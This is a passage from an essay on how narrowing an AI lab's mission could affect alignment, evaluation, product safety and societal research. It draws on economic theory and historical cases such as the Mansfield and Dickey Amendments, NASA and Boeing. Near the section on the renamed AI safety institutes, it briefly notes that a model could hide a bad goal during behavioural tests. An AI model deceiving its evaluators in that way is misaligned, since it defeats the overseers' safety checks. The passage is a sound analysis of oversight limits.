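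Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, applies this argument to the popular proposal that central banks should help fight climate change. A central bank doesn't have enough staff to verify companies' claims about their emissions. If it takes on the job without more resources, it may have to neglect inflation, especially if the politicians who influence its leaders' careers care more about the climate. Its leaders can then excuse poor results on one goal by pointing to the other. Independent central banks with narrower missions have been better at keeping inflation down than the politically controlled ones that came before them.

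An AI lab that aligns its models, advises governments and studies the future of work could do all three badly, and respond to every complaint about its alignment research by pointing to a good report on jobs. A lab that has promised only to build safe AGI doesn't have that excuse, so people who worry about AI risk might reasonably prefer it.

But Tirole's argument depends on someone else being able to do the work that the agency drops. Governments have better tools than central banks for cutting emissions, such as a carbon price. Where governments fail to act, he accepts that a central bank might step in as a very last resort. He also accepts as valid the criticism that unforeseen events can justify going beyond a narrow mission. In one of his examples, European regulators punished German carmakers for colluding to avoid emissions rules. The collusion had benefited car buyers, so this was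 an odd case for a competition authority, whose job is to protect consumers. Tirole thinks the outcome was right, even though environment ministries should have enforced the rules.

Economists at universities can study AI and unemployment without working at a lab, although they would miss the lab's data on how people use its models. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities unless the lab gives them access. So the argument for dropping side goals is fairly good for societal research but poor for evaluation, where the lab's position resembles the competition authority's.

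Researchers whose bosses don't notice their work may still want to impress people outside the lab. Tirole observes that lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission emphasize the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each group wants to impress its own profession. A societal researcher at a lab could similarly keep doing good work for readers at universities and rival labs. If so, she would write more papers and fewer internal memos after the lab narrowed its mission, as long as it still let her publish.

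### What managers can count

Some American schools have considered paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents worry that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that the opponents could be right even if the tests are accurate. When two tasks compete for one person's time, rewarding the one the employer can measure draws effort away from the one it can't.

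In one version of their model, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, but also to work with care and attention to detail, which she can't measure. If the job is worthless without any care, her best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. Economists usually explain fixed pay by people's dislike of financial risk, but this result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

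Fast-food contracts are roughly what the theory predicts. Franchisees at chains like McDonald's keep at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned stores, which are otherwise very similar, typically get no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee will look after the long-term value of the business because they own it, but a salaried manager with a big sales bonus might let it run down.

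AI labs can count benchmark scores, users and revenue much more easily than harm that didn't happen. If a narrower mission comes with bigger rewards for what a lab can count, some safety work will gain and some will lose, and the division won't quite match the four kinds. Alignment research that makes a model follow instructions will do well because its results are visible in the product. Researchers looking for hidden goals may find nothing for a year, and managers can't tell whether there was anything to find. Evaluators can report how many tests they ran, which rewards running them quickly. Product safety staff can reduce the number of complaints, but the rare and terrible cases hardly affect the total. A policy researcher's best work may influence a law five years later without anyone being able to prove it.

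Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. They also find that two people should never share responsibility for the same small task. Both results favor a separate safety team over making safety part of everyone's job, because an engineer with a launch bonus will be tempted to skimp on safety checks. But both results depend on the boss wanting both tasks done. If the boss has lost interest in safety, a separate team only makes the safety work easier to find and cut.

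Their model also explains why a boss might want a scope rule. An employer can get more of a task either by rewarding it or by forbidding the alternatives. When the main work is hard to measure, rewards work badly and employers should rely more on bans. In their example, an employer can safely give a salesperson on commission more freedom to do personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. Progress toward AGI is hard to measure from month to month, so an AI lab has more reason to forbid distractions than a call center does.

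Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case in which an employer should allow one task and forbid another that is worth more for any given amount of time, because employees would spend too long on the forbidden one. Similarly, a lab's executives may declare societal research out of scope even if they see value in it, because they think too many of their engineers would enjoy it. The comparison is loose because in this part of the model the forbidden tasks benefit only the employee, like personal phone calls, while societal research is meant to benefit other people.

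In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) argues that government agencies neglect a goal when it is hard to measure and also interferes with a goal that is easier to measure. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must make sure that new drugs are safe, which takes time, but must also get them to patients quickly. An agency could solve the problem by learning to measure the neglected goal, but Biber thinks that its sense of mission, habits and staff's professional outlook often prevent this.

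An evaluator who asks for two more weeks before a release faces the same conflict as the drug regulators, whereas a labor economist almost never delays a release. Biber's theory therefore implies that evaluators have more to fear than economists, which is the reverse of what the wording of "AGI focus" suggests. Both predictions could come true if the economists lost their jobs and the evaluators kept theirs but were refused the extra two weeks.

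### Tasks at the edge of the mission

People can also neglect a task when nobody has forbidden it and their pay gives them no reason to neglect it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that each government agency builds a culture around its critical tasks. This culture is useful because, as Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* explains, staff with a strong sense of mission already know how to do things and which shortcuts are acceptable, so they need less managing. They also enjoy their work more, because they can tell when they are doing it properly.

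The drawback is that they give "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to everything else. Wilson gives several examples in a passage that Tirole quotes. Diplomats take little interest in embassy security. Admirals who made their names on aircraft carriers don't press for more minesweepers. Narcotics agents play down improper prescriptions by doctors, an example that the opioid epidemic has made more convincing.

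Diplomats at the State Department didn't think of embassy security as diplomacy, even though it was always within the department's scope. If narrowing works the same way at a lab, safety staff will lose status well before they lose funding. A product safety team could keep its whole budget even as the best engineers don't want to join and other teams send over their launch plans the night before launch.

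Alignment researchers may welcome a narrower mission if a lab's staff think that making AGI safe is part of making AGI. Alignment would then be one of the critical tasks, and talented people would compete to do it. Wilson himself favored focus. According to Tirole's 2023 paper, he wanted agencies to define a set of critical tasks and mostly resist new ones that differed from them.

It is harder to say whether executives can produce this effect by announcing a new value. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarizes Wilson's view that front-line staff define an agency's culture through what they do and what they teach newcomers. People at other levels have different roles and incentives, and problems can go unaddressed between levels. Law & Liberty adds that executives who try to change an agency's sense of mission often meet considerable resistance. A lab with many long-serving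 safety staff might therefore carry on much as before for a year or two after its mission narrows, and the danger would come as those staff left.

A forceful leader, however, can sometimes change an organization's mission. Tirole's earlier paper mentions Gifford Pinchot, who from 1898 turned the federal forestry service from studying forests to managing them, partly by training the staff himself in the new purpose. Chief executives of AI labs have at least as much control over their staff as Pinchot had over his.

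### Giving the work another name

Staff whose work falls outside the mission can describe that work differently. Management researchers call this issue selling, a term Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford developed in 1993 for how employees get top managers to pay attention to an issue. A common tactic is to present the issue as a business matter. An evaluator can accurately call a test for hacking skills a measurement of the model's capabilities. A product safety researcher can present a study of distressed users as a study of why people stop trusting the product.

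This can work even after a clear refusal. Some middle managers at Intel wanted to make add-on boards for personal computers, but its strategic planners turned them down. Rotemberg and Saloner report that the idea then got support from Intel's internal venture program and became a separate business. The "A(G)I" in OpenAI's job listing may be a small example of relabeling, though the team might have meant it only as a joke.

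Relabeling makes a narrowing look worse than it is, since a team can disappear from the organization chart while its members do the same work under a new name. But the new name can lead to goal displacement, gradually changing the work. As a small-scale example, suppose a researcher gets money to study loneliness among chatbot users by promising to explain why customers cancel. If the two questions need different surveys, she will have to run the one about cancellations.

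Staff can relabel some of the four kinds of safety work more easily than others. Alignment researchers hardly need to relabel theirs if the mission mentions safe AGI. Evaluators and product safety staff can give plausible business reasons for their work. A study of how AI affects elections is much harder to justify as a product improvement, and staff who try may lose some credibility.

People can also put a safety label on work that has little to do with safety, and a broad mission gives them more reason to. Tirole describes a similar worry about competition law. If regulators let companies cooperate for the sake of the environment, some will use that as a cover for fixing prices. At a lab that rewards anything called safety, a team that wants to build a more capable model has a motive to say it will help safety research. A narrower mission would remove some of that motive, and the remaining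 safety budget might buy more actual safety work. This is an attractive argument for focus, but it assumes that managers can tell safety work from mislabeled work when they decide what to cut.

### Who joins and who leaves

Over several years, hiring may matter more than any of this. According to Wilson, a clear mission makes it easier to recruit specialists because they know what they are joining. A lab that promises safe AGI and little else should find it easier to attract alignment researchers. It will also put off people who want to study elections or labor markets. Some who already work there will leave, as some Coinbase staff did after the cryptocurrency exchange narrowed its mission in 2020.

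A team can shrink without layoffs. If a policy team of 20 loses 15% of its members each year and the lab decides that replacing them isn't a priority, about 12 are left after three years. No executive decided to cut the team by 40%, and the lab can truthfully say that it laid no one off. The first visible sign would be a lack of job listings.

The people who leave are also the ones who would have objected to the next cut. Biber points out that agencies' need to recruit and keep committed employees makes it harder for them to give neglected goals more weight later. A forest service full of people who joined to produce timber can't easily become a conservation agency, even if Congress rewrites its mandate. Similarly, a lab that restored its old mission after five years wouldn't get its old staff back.

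A team named in the mission can benefit from who chooses to join the lab. Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that professionals bring a sense of mission to an agency and that specialists have stronger incentives. An alignment team whose members chose the lab for its promise of safety would be awkward to ignore. But they could also leave together if they stopped believing the promise, which would make the lab more fragile.

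### The case for no effect

All of these theories assume that somebody acts on the official wording. The rival prediction is decoupling, in which an organization adopts the wording to satisfy outsiders while its staff do whatever they think works. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt much of their official structure because outsiders expect it.

If the official wording of OpenAI's mission doesn't affect its daily work, safety budgets and job listings should follow the same path after each edit as before it, and any changes should have other causes and happen at other times.

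Decoupling applies to the old wording too, so it is only partly reassuring. A company can praise safety on its website while giving the people responsible for it no power, and some ethics staff at technology companies have described roughly this to interviewers. If OpenAI's earlier promises were partly for show, deleting them did less damage than it seemed to, and restoring them would also help less.

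Decoupling is more likely for a phrase in a tax form than for an order from executives who control the budgets. A value on a careers page falls somewhere in between, and its effect depends mostly on whether managers use it in promotion reviews and budget meetings. A rule that everybody ignores can start to matter if a new manager reads it literally.

The table gives the predictions for a scope rule like "AGI focus", which names safe AGI and excludes whatever doesn't help with it.

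| Mechanism | Alignment research | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Product safety | Policy and societal research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption incentives | Gains, with fewer rival projects | Gains if managers count tests as part of safe AGI | Gains only if managers think the product serves AGI | Loses, since no manager will adopt its findings |
| Focused careers | Gains recognition | Gains if colleagues see the results | Depends on the lab's other values | Loses recognition inside and turns to outside readers |
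| Measurable tasks | Gains where it improves products; the search for hidden goals loses | Keeps its tests but loses time, above all when it delays a release | Common complaints get attention; rare, severe cases don't | Loses, as the hardest work to measure |
| Sense of mission | Gains prestige | Depends on whether staff think of testing as part of building AGI | Keeps its budget but loses prestige | Gets perfunctory attention |
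| Relabeling | Little need for it | Easy, as capability measurement | Fairly easy, as customer trust | Difficult, and may change the work |
| Hiring and departure | Attracts specialists | Attracts specialists if the lab still listens to them | Slow losses if the work lacks prestige | Shrinks without layoffs |
| Decoupling | No change | No change | No change | No change |

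## Public research bodies whose remit was narrowed

AI labs publish little about what they spend on each kind of safety work, so theories about the effects of narrow missions are hard to test on them. Government research bodies are easier to check because legislators debate their budgets in public. The US Congress narrowed the scope of public research by law in 1969, with the Mansfield Amendment, and in 1996, with the Dickey Amendment. NASA's leaders narrowed the agency's mission in 2006 by rewriting a sentence in its mission statement. In 2025 the British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes and shortened the list of topics they cover.

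### The Mansfield Amendment

The US Navy once funded research for 14 years on how diet prevents tooth decay. The Air Force paid for a study of migrating swans, and the Army supported projects in abstract geometry. In November 1969, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969) denied defense money to any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule was named after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield.

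The Defense Department had to enforce the test itself. In December 1969 its deputy secretary told the armed services to end every project that failed, and managers had to explain each project's purpose in writing. Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out how the review had gone. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, from June 1970, describes a somewhat muddled process. Senior officials had not defined "direct and apparent", and one official thought that nobody should, so each reviewer used his own judgment.

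Those judgments varied widely. Of 200 Navy projects in general physics, the scientists closest to the work rejected 5, and their superiors raised the total to 47. An Air Force team rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a more senior official restored 73, partly because the team had no astronomers. The swan study ended because the review panel thought it would help naturalists and not the Air Force. The Navy dropped the tooth decay research because most sailors didn't stay in the service long.

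The services rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects. These accounted for $8.8 million of the 1970 budget, only about 2% of the department's basic research funding, and the department canceled only $2.2 million of planned spending. GAO warned that one year's figure understates the loss, since many projects had run for a decade or more. In earlier years, 72 of the rejected Air Force projects had received nearly $19 million.

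The cuts also fell unevenly. The Air Force rejected 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, but anyone who looked only at the department's total would have missed the end of that program. A lab's total safety spending could hide the loss of a team in the same way. However, a senior defense official told GAO that the exercise had been useful, because top management had never before looked at the research in detail.

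The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Defense Department agency that funded much of the early research on computing, reviewed 403 projects and rejected none. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had already steered the agency toward military work in 1967 and 1968. The General Accounting Office (GAO) was not fully convinced and questioned a $9.6 million project to build computing tools for behavioral scientists, which looked more like a job for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian funder of basic research. Officials in the armed services admitted that almost any project could pass if someone described it in the right phrases.

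This relabeling allowed a lot of research to continue, but it was awkward on campus because the Vietnam War had made military research unpopular. Physics Today reported in early 1970 that some university researchers had told militant students their work was pure science, and now feared having to defend it to them as "military." Others were glad that the military might have less influence on universities.

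The auditors looked only at the first few months. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, covers a longer period and finds a larger effect. It finds that the amendment was short-lived but, together with the mood behind it, led the government to favor research with quicker results. ARPA's computing office had once classified all its computer research as basic. By the early 1970s more than half of its budget was for "exploratory development", which accounted for most of the office's growth after 1971. (The book misquotes the amendment's test as "direct or apparent", which would have been much easier to pass.)

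J.C.R. Licklider, who had started the agency's computing office in the early 1960s with a free hand, found it much changed when he returned to run it in 1974. After he left, the agency had trouble finding a successor. One program manager remembered pressure in the 1970s to produce "stuff that looked like it had a short applications horizon".

It's unclear how much of this the amendment caused. The cost of the war was also squeezing the Pentagon's research budgets. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, came from industry and wanted applications. Defense funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975, more than five years after the law passed, so one clause is unlikely to be the only cause. The National Academies also attribute part of the change to the normal aging of an organization that no longer had to prove its field was worth funding.

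University computing research survived the Mansfield restrictions. Much of the basic work moved to the NSF, and the government had requested a larger NSF budget partly to pick up good projects that the military dropped. ARPA's applied programs produced the ARPANET and the protocols that the internet runs on. In 1978 the agency, by then called DARPA, began a chip-design program that funded research with only indirect military uses, which Mansfield's test would presumably have ruled out. According to the National Academies, the Defense Department provided about 60% of federal funding for computer science research between 1976 and 1995.

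### The Dickey Amendment

In 1996, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, had added the restriction to a spending bill. It didn't mention research, yet the agency funded hardly any research on guns for the next two decades.

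Schwartz (2019), in *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*, explains how Congress could enforce the rider. Federal employees who willfully spend money that Congress hasn't granted can be fined up to $5,000 and imprisoned for up to two years. The rider expires every year, but Congress has renewed it each time. The CDC could also have asked the GAO to rule in advance on whether a particular study was allowed.

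The most important threat was less formal. The CDC had reportedly spent $2.6 million on gun research the year before, and in a report attached to the bill, Congress told it to spend exactly that amount on traumatic brain injuries instead. Such reports don't usually bind an agency legally, but an agency that ignores one annoys the people who decide its next budget.

The CDC gave its own explanation to government auditors in 2017. It said it had always read the rule as a ban on advocacy and not on research. It had held back because it lost the $2.6 million and learned that more cuts could follow if the research went on. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later came under the same rule and told the auditors that it didn't find it so limiting. The two agencies had the same wording and behaved differently, which is good evidence that the CDC was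 reacting to the threat. (The NIH also had less reason to be afraid, since Congress hadn't singled it out in 1996.)

Mother Jones' *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA* reports that the CDC's funding for gun research fell by 96% between 1996 and 2012, a figure from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for gun control. In a post quoted by The Blaze, the gun industry's trade association says that the CDC was never barred from studying guns, and mentions studies of suicide and of shootings in Wilmington, Delaware. Both claims could be true, because a 96% cut would still leave money for a few studies. The CDC has admitted that it held back, so a large fall is believable, whatever its exact size.

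Greenberg (2018) recounts in *Spending bill's gun research line* that the CDC kept funding some gun studies for a few years after the amendment. Then in 1999 Mark Rosenberg, who ran its injury center, lost his job, and funding plummeted. Rosenberg describes the amendment as a warning that Congress could make life miserable for an agency that studied guns. But he also calls it a compromise, since it gave nervous politicians an excuse to keep paying for the rest of the center's work. The head of an AI lab's safety division might similarly give up an unpopular team to protect the others.

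In 2015 House Republicans tried to stretch the rule well beyond the law by writing that its purpose was to prevent any spending on gun research, including data collection that might one day support limits on guns. Two years later their report returned to the original wording, but in the meantime a CDC manager would have had reason to avoid the subject.

Gun violence research outside the government also seems to have declined relative to other fields, though the pattern is odd. Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, counted American papers on gun violence as a share of all papers in the clinical, life and social sciences. The share grew by about 18% a year from 1984 to 1996 and was roughly flat until 2002. It then fell by about 8% a year until 2011, a total drop of more than half.

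The loss of federal funding was probably one of several causes of the decline. The break in 1996 is consistent with the amendment having had an effect, but the CDC is a health agency, and the steepest long decline was in the social sciences, at almost 10% a year. The decline in clinical research lasted only four years and wasn't statistically significant. The overall share also began rising again in 2011, years before Congress restored any money.

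HuffPost reports a larger fall, of 64%, in publications between 1998 and 2012. This is probably also a fall in share, because Chien and colleagues cite an earlier count in which the number of papers stayed level from 1999 to 2012 while science as a whole grew.

The return of funding is the best test of whether the wording mattered. In 2013 President Obama directed the CDC and its sister agencies to study the causes of gun violence. According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the NIH then funded three studies explicitly about firearm injury. In March 2018 Congress added a sentence to a spending bill noting that the CDC had the authority to do such research, but provided no new money. Daniel Webster, who ran a gun policy center at Johns Hopkins University, told Greenberg that he didn't think the sentence changed anything.

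In a December 2019 deal, Congress gave the CDC and the NIH $12.5 million each for research on gun violence, as Good Morning America reported, but left the Dickey Amendment in force. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that grants from 2020 to 2022 averaged about $16.3 million a year from the CDC and $33.5 million from the NIH.

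In September 2025, House Republicans proposed cutting the CDC's share of the new gun research funding to zero, according to the gun-control group Giffords (2025). But the CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* allots $12.5 million for 2026, the same as for 2025. That is more than double the 1996 amount after inflation, under a rule whose key wording hasn't changed in 30 years.

Money alone didn't repair the field. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* argues that the long gap left researchers with data too scattered to be of much use for national policy. Other agencies had kept some of the work going, above all the National Institute of Justice, which funds research on crime, but their interests were different. Lin and colleagues found that 57% of the papers with health-agency funding dealt with suicide, compared with 7% of those funded by the justice institute. A body that takes over work another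 organization has dropped may continue only the part that fits its own mission.

Dickey himself came to regret what had happened. "I wish we had started the proper research," he told HuffPost.

### NASA and the home planet

In 2002 Sean O'Keefe, then head of NASA, added the phrase "to understand and protect our home planet" to the agency's mission statement. The rest of the statement was about exploring the universe, searching for life and inspiring future explorers. According to Mongabay's *NASA no longer seeks to “understand and protect” Earth* (2006), NASA replaced the whole statement in February 2006 with "to pioneer the future in space exploration, scientific discovery and aeronautics research".

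The new wording removed a purpose that Earth scientists could cite, but it didn't put Earth science out of scope, because studying the climate still counts as scientific discovery. Nobody at NASA could get into trouble for studying the Earth, either. Dawson (2006) notes in *NASA makes a statement* that the new statement came out in the agency's budget proposal for 2007 and that NASA's leaders hadn't consulted its scientists. A spokesman attributed the lack of consultation to the management style of O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin, and said the new mission reflected President Bush's plan to send people back to the Moon and eventually to Mars.

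Many of the scientists were alarmed when they found out that summer. They told the New York Times that the old phrase had influenced their research priorities. Union of Concerned Scientists' *At NASA, Earth is Removed from Mission Statement* (2007) explains that agencies routinely use their mission statements to justify funding decisions, so scientists expected money to move away from studies of the Earth. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Senators Collins and Lieberman Raise Concerns Over Changes to NASA Mission Statement* (2006) includes a letter in which the two senators made a similar complaint to Griffin.

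Some also suspected that NASA had dropped the phrase with James Hansen, its best-known climate scientist, in mind. Hansen had repeatedly quoted it the previous winter, when he said that political appointees were threatening him for speaking about greenhouse gases. NASA officials called the timing "pure coincidence", according to UPI's *Earth Dropped From NASA Mission Statement* (2006).

The budgets don't fit the scientists' fear very well, because the cuts began before the mission changed. For 2006, while the old mission was still in place, NASA requested $1.36 billion for Earth science, which SpaceNews reports was 8% less than in 2005 and 12% less than in 2004. By early 2007, the Earth science budget had dropped about 30% since 2000 after inflation, according to the American Institute of Physics' policy newsletter. The phrase about the home planet was in the mission for four of those years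 and evidently didn't prevent the cuts.

After the deletion, NASA's spending plans look flat. The budget that contained the new mission combined Earth science with research on the Sun, and NASA planned to raise the total from $2.164 billion in 2006 to $2.390 billion in 2011, about 2% a year, or roughly the rate of inflation. For 2008, NASA requested $1.497 billion for Earth science and its applications, up from the $1.36 billion it had wanted two years earlier. The two figures may not cover the same programs, however.

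NASA had bigger reasons to move money than the change in its mission statement, including the Moon plan and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Earth science had also lost status before NASA removed it from the mission. In 2004, NASA merged it with space science into a single organization and stopped keeping separate budgets for the two. The new mission statement seems to describe decisions that NASA's leaders had already made, much like OpenAI's deletion of the words about financial return. Earth science might still have done better if the phrase had stayed in the mission statement.

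### Two AI safety institutes with new names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models, and the United States soon followed with an institute of the same name. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

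In June 2025 the US Commerce Department replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department gave the center a similar list of risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

Both bodies belong to government departments, so a minister or secretary could enforce the new remit without passing a law. They had much less power over AI companies, which voluntarily let the British institute test unreleased models.

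Of the four kinds of safety work, these changes clearly favor dangerous-capability evaluation. Research on bias and on AI's wider effects on society lost its official backing. This roughly matches the theories about narrow missions, which predict that work named in the new wording will be favored over work it leaves out.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, see the new names as part of a wider retreat from checking models for catastrophic risks before release, at least in how governments talk. They point out that the international AI summits also changed names, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. They add that each change had its own cause.

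That reading seems too gloomy about the British institute, because its remit still includes biological weapons, which are among the most catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu list the institute among the testers that have expanded their voluntary access to leading labs' models, so its remit narrowed over roughly the same period that its opportunities for testing grew. This could support the view that focus helps safety work, though some of the access agreements date from 2024, before the institute was renamed, and access is only one resource.

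An outside tester usually sees how a model behaves, not how it works inside. A model that hides a bad goal during a test can behave exactly like one that has no such goal, so more behavioral tests can't establish that a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu describe pressures on governments and companies to accept these tests anyway, because they are faster and simpler than examining a model's internal workings. An institute could therefore run more tests every year and still neglect the hardest part of its job, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measurable tasks.

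### Whether laws move money more reliably than announcements

Congress's two laws shifted funding, while NASA's announcement seems to have followed a shift already under way. The wording of the laws is a poor guide to how much funding they shifted. The Mansfield Amendment banned a whole class of research but initially affected about 2% of the research budget. The Dickey Amendment nearly ended the CDC's work on guns, although it didn't ban any research.

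The difference probably comes from who checked the work. The Defense Department judged its own thousands of projects by a test nobody had defined. The CDC had one small program that hostile members of Congress could find in the budget, and they had just shown that they would take away its funding. At an AI lab, a societal research team of a dozen people looks much more like the CDC's gun program, while alignment research spread across many engineering teams looks more like defense physics, where managers could protect a project by describing it differently.

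Gun research also comes close to an experiment, because Congress changed the wording in 2018 and the funding in 2019, and large grants came only after the funding changed. The wording was therefore probably never the main obstacle, although the 2018 sentence may have made the 2019 funding deal easier to reach.

These cases don't prove that laws are generally more reliable. They became famous because people protested. A narrowing that had no effect, or that everyone liked, would be much less likely to lead to a GAO audit or an angry letter from two senators. The three older cases are also all American, and in each of them a war, a lobby or a Moon program created pressure for the same change as the new wording.

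A chief executive who declares work out of scope at an AI lab usually controls the budget too, and doesn't need to win a vote every year to maintain the pressure. If the executive also checks whether staff obey, the rule could work more like the Dickey Amendment than NASA's mission statement, even though it has no law behind it, and managers might give up more work than they were asked to.

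## Firms, nonprofits and hazardous industries whose goals narrowed

Two chief executives have used that kind of control openly. In September 2020 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a rule about what didn't belong at work, and the software company Basecamp announced its own in April 2021. Microfinance lenders, Boeing and NASA's shuttle program made no such announcement. They gradually gave more weight to cost, profit or schedule while their official purposes stayed much the same, which is closer to mission drift than to narrowing. These cases are also better documented, partly because two of them ended in disaster.

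### Coinbase and Basecamp

Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that Coinbase was a "mission focused company". It would not engage in social activism or advocate for political causes or candidates, which he called "a distraction from our mission" (Hackett, 2020, *There is no such thing as ‘apolitical culture’*).

Some Coinbase employees had walked out that June in a dispute over Black Lives Matter. Crowdfund Insider's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong Clarifies that Digital Asset Exchange Is “Laser-Focused”* describes Armstrong's aim as keeping teams united and achieving "sustained high performance". CoinDesk's *Coinbase's 'Mission' Violates the Spirit of Bitcoin* (2020) objects that he was inconsistent, because Coinbase would still be political about Bitcoin. Under the rule, as under "AGI focus", work was judged by whether it served the mission, and management decided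 what did.

Employees who disagreed could leave with four to six months' pay, depending on how long they had worked there. On October 8, Armstrong told staff that 60 people, about 5% of the company, had accepted the offer. He also said that employees from underrepresented groups had not left in disproportionate numbers.

The rule didn't stop Coinbase from hiring. It had 1,249 employees at the end of 2020 and 3,730 a year later, according to its securities filings. But cryptocurrency prices soared in 2021 and the company went public that April, so it would probably have grown quickly under any policy. When prices fell in 2022, it laid off 18% of its staff. None of this shows whether the people who stayed worked better, which was Armstrong's main claim.

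Basecamp lost a much larger share of its staff. Jason Fried, its chief executive, banned political and societal discussions on the company's internal account, disbanded employee committees and reminded everyone that their job was to make software. He and his co-founder offered up to six months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave. The journalist Casey Newton reported at the time that about a third of the 57 or so employees left, including the heads of marketing and customer support.

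The two rules were worded similarly, so the difference is better explained by how many people were doing what each rule excluded. About 20 Basecamp employees had volunteered for a diversity council, which the ban on committees ended, and the company was in a bitter argument over a list staff had kept of customers' funny names. Coinbase mostly ruled out things it hadn't been doing much of.

An AI lab's overall departure rate can hide the loss of a team, just as the Defense Department's research total hid smaller losses within it under the Mansfield Amendment. If 5% of staff leave a lab of 1,000, those 50 people could be the entire policy and societal research staff.

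### What microfinance lenders' loan sizes show

Researchers who suspect microfinance lenders of drifting away from the poor can't easily measure each borrower's wealth, so they usually look at average loan size, often as a share of national income per person. Many also look at the share of borrowers who are women. They then test whether either measure changes as a lender becomes more profitable or commercial.

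Fixed processing costs are one reason to expect drift. If a loan of any size costs $20 to process, a lender has to charge 20% to recover that cost on a $100 loan but only 2% on a $1,000 loan. A manager under pressure to make a profit will therefore prefer to make the larger loan, even if the lender's stated mission is to serve small borrowers.

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) examined 124 lenders in 49 countries. It found that lenders could serve poor people and make a profit, but faced a trade-off between profit and serving the very poorest. A 2011 paper by the same economists looked at how government supervision, which is expensive to comply with, affected 245 large lenders. After adjusting for existing differences between supervised lenders and others, they found that supervision was associated with larger loans and less lending to women, but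 not with significantly lower profits. Lenders seem to have protected their profits by serving fewer of the customers who cost the most per dollar lent.

*Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) followed lenders from many countries over 11 years and found less cause for concern. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not shifted toward city customers or from group loans to individual ones. But loans tended to grow where average profits or costs rose.

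These results conflict less than they seem to. Cull and colleagues mainly compared lenders with one another, while Mersland and Strøm asked whether the industry as a whole had shifted. A trade-off between lenders can exist for years without the industry shifting toward one side of it. The lenders Mersland and Strøm studied had also all paid for or accepted an outside rating, so they may have been better run than most.

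Average loan size is also a disputed measure of mission drift. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, point out that the average can rise because a lender offers reliable borrowers more each time, or because it uses profits from better-off customers to subsidize poor ones. For example, if a lender with 1,000 borrowers at $100 each adds 200 borrowers at $1,000 each, its average loan rises from $100 to $250, even though it has kept all its poor customers.

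It is easy to make the same mistake with an AI lab. If a lab hires 1,000 salespeople and keeps its safety staff at 100, safety's share of the workforce will fall even though the lab has cut no safety jobs. The safety teams may have lost influence, but the smaller share alone doesn't prove it.

### Boeing's engineers under cost and schedule pressure

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, links a change of emphasis at Boeing to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker. Boeing never declared engineering out of scope, but Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

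The committee investigated Boeing after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months on the report, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and about two dozen formal interviews.

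They found that engineers often lost arguments about cost and schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics to save money. The next year, an engineer asked for a system, already used on Boeing's 787, that would give pilots a second, computed measure of airspeed. Managers refused because of the cost and because the system might have required airlines to train pilots in simulators. Senior program officials kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the head of the program called an "excitement generator".

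The findings about independence are more relevant to AI labs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets some Boeing employees check designs. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA. When Boeing surveyed more than 520 of them in November 2016, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. They named their workload, the schedule and their dual role among the causes, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

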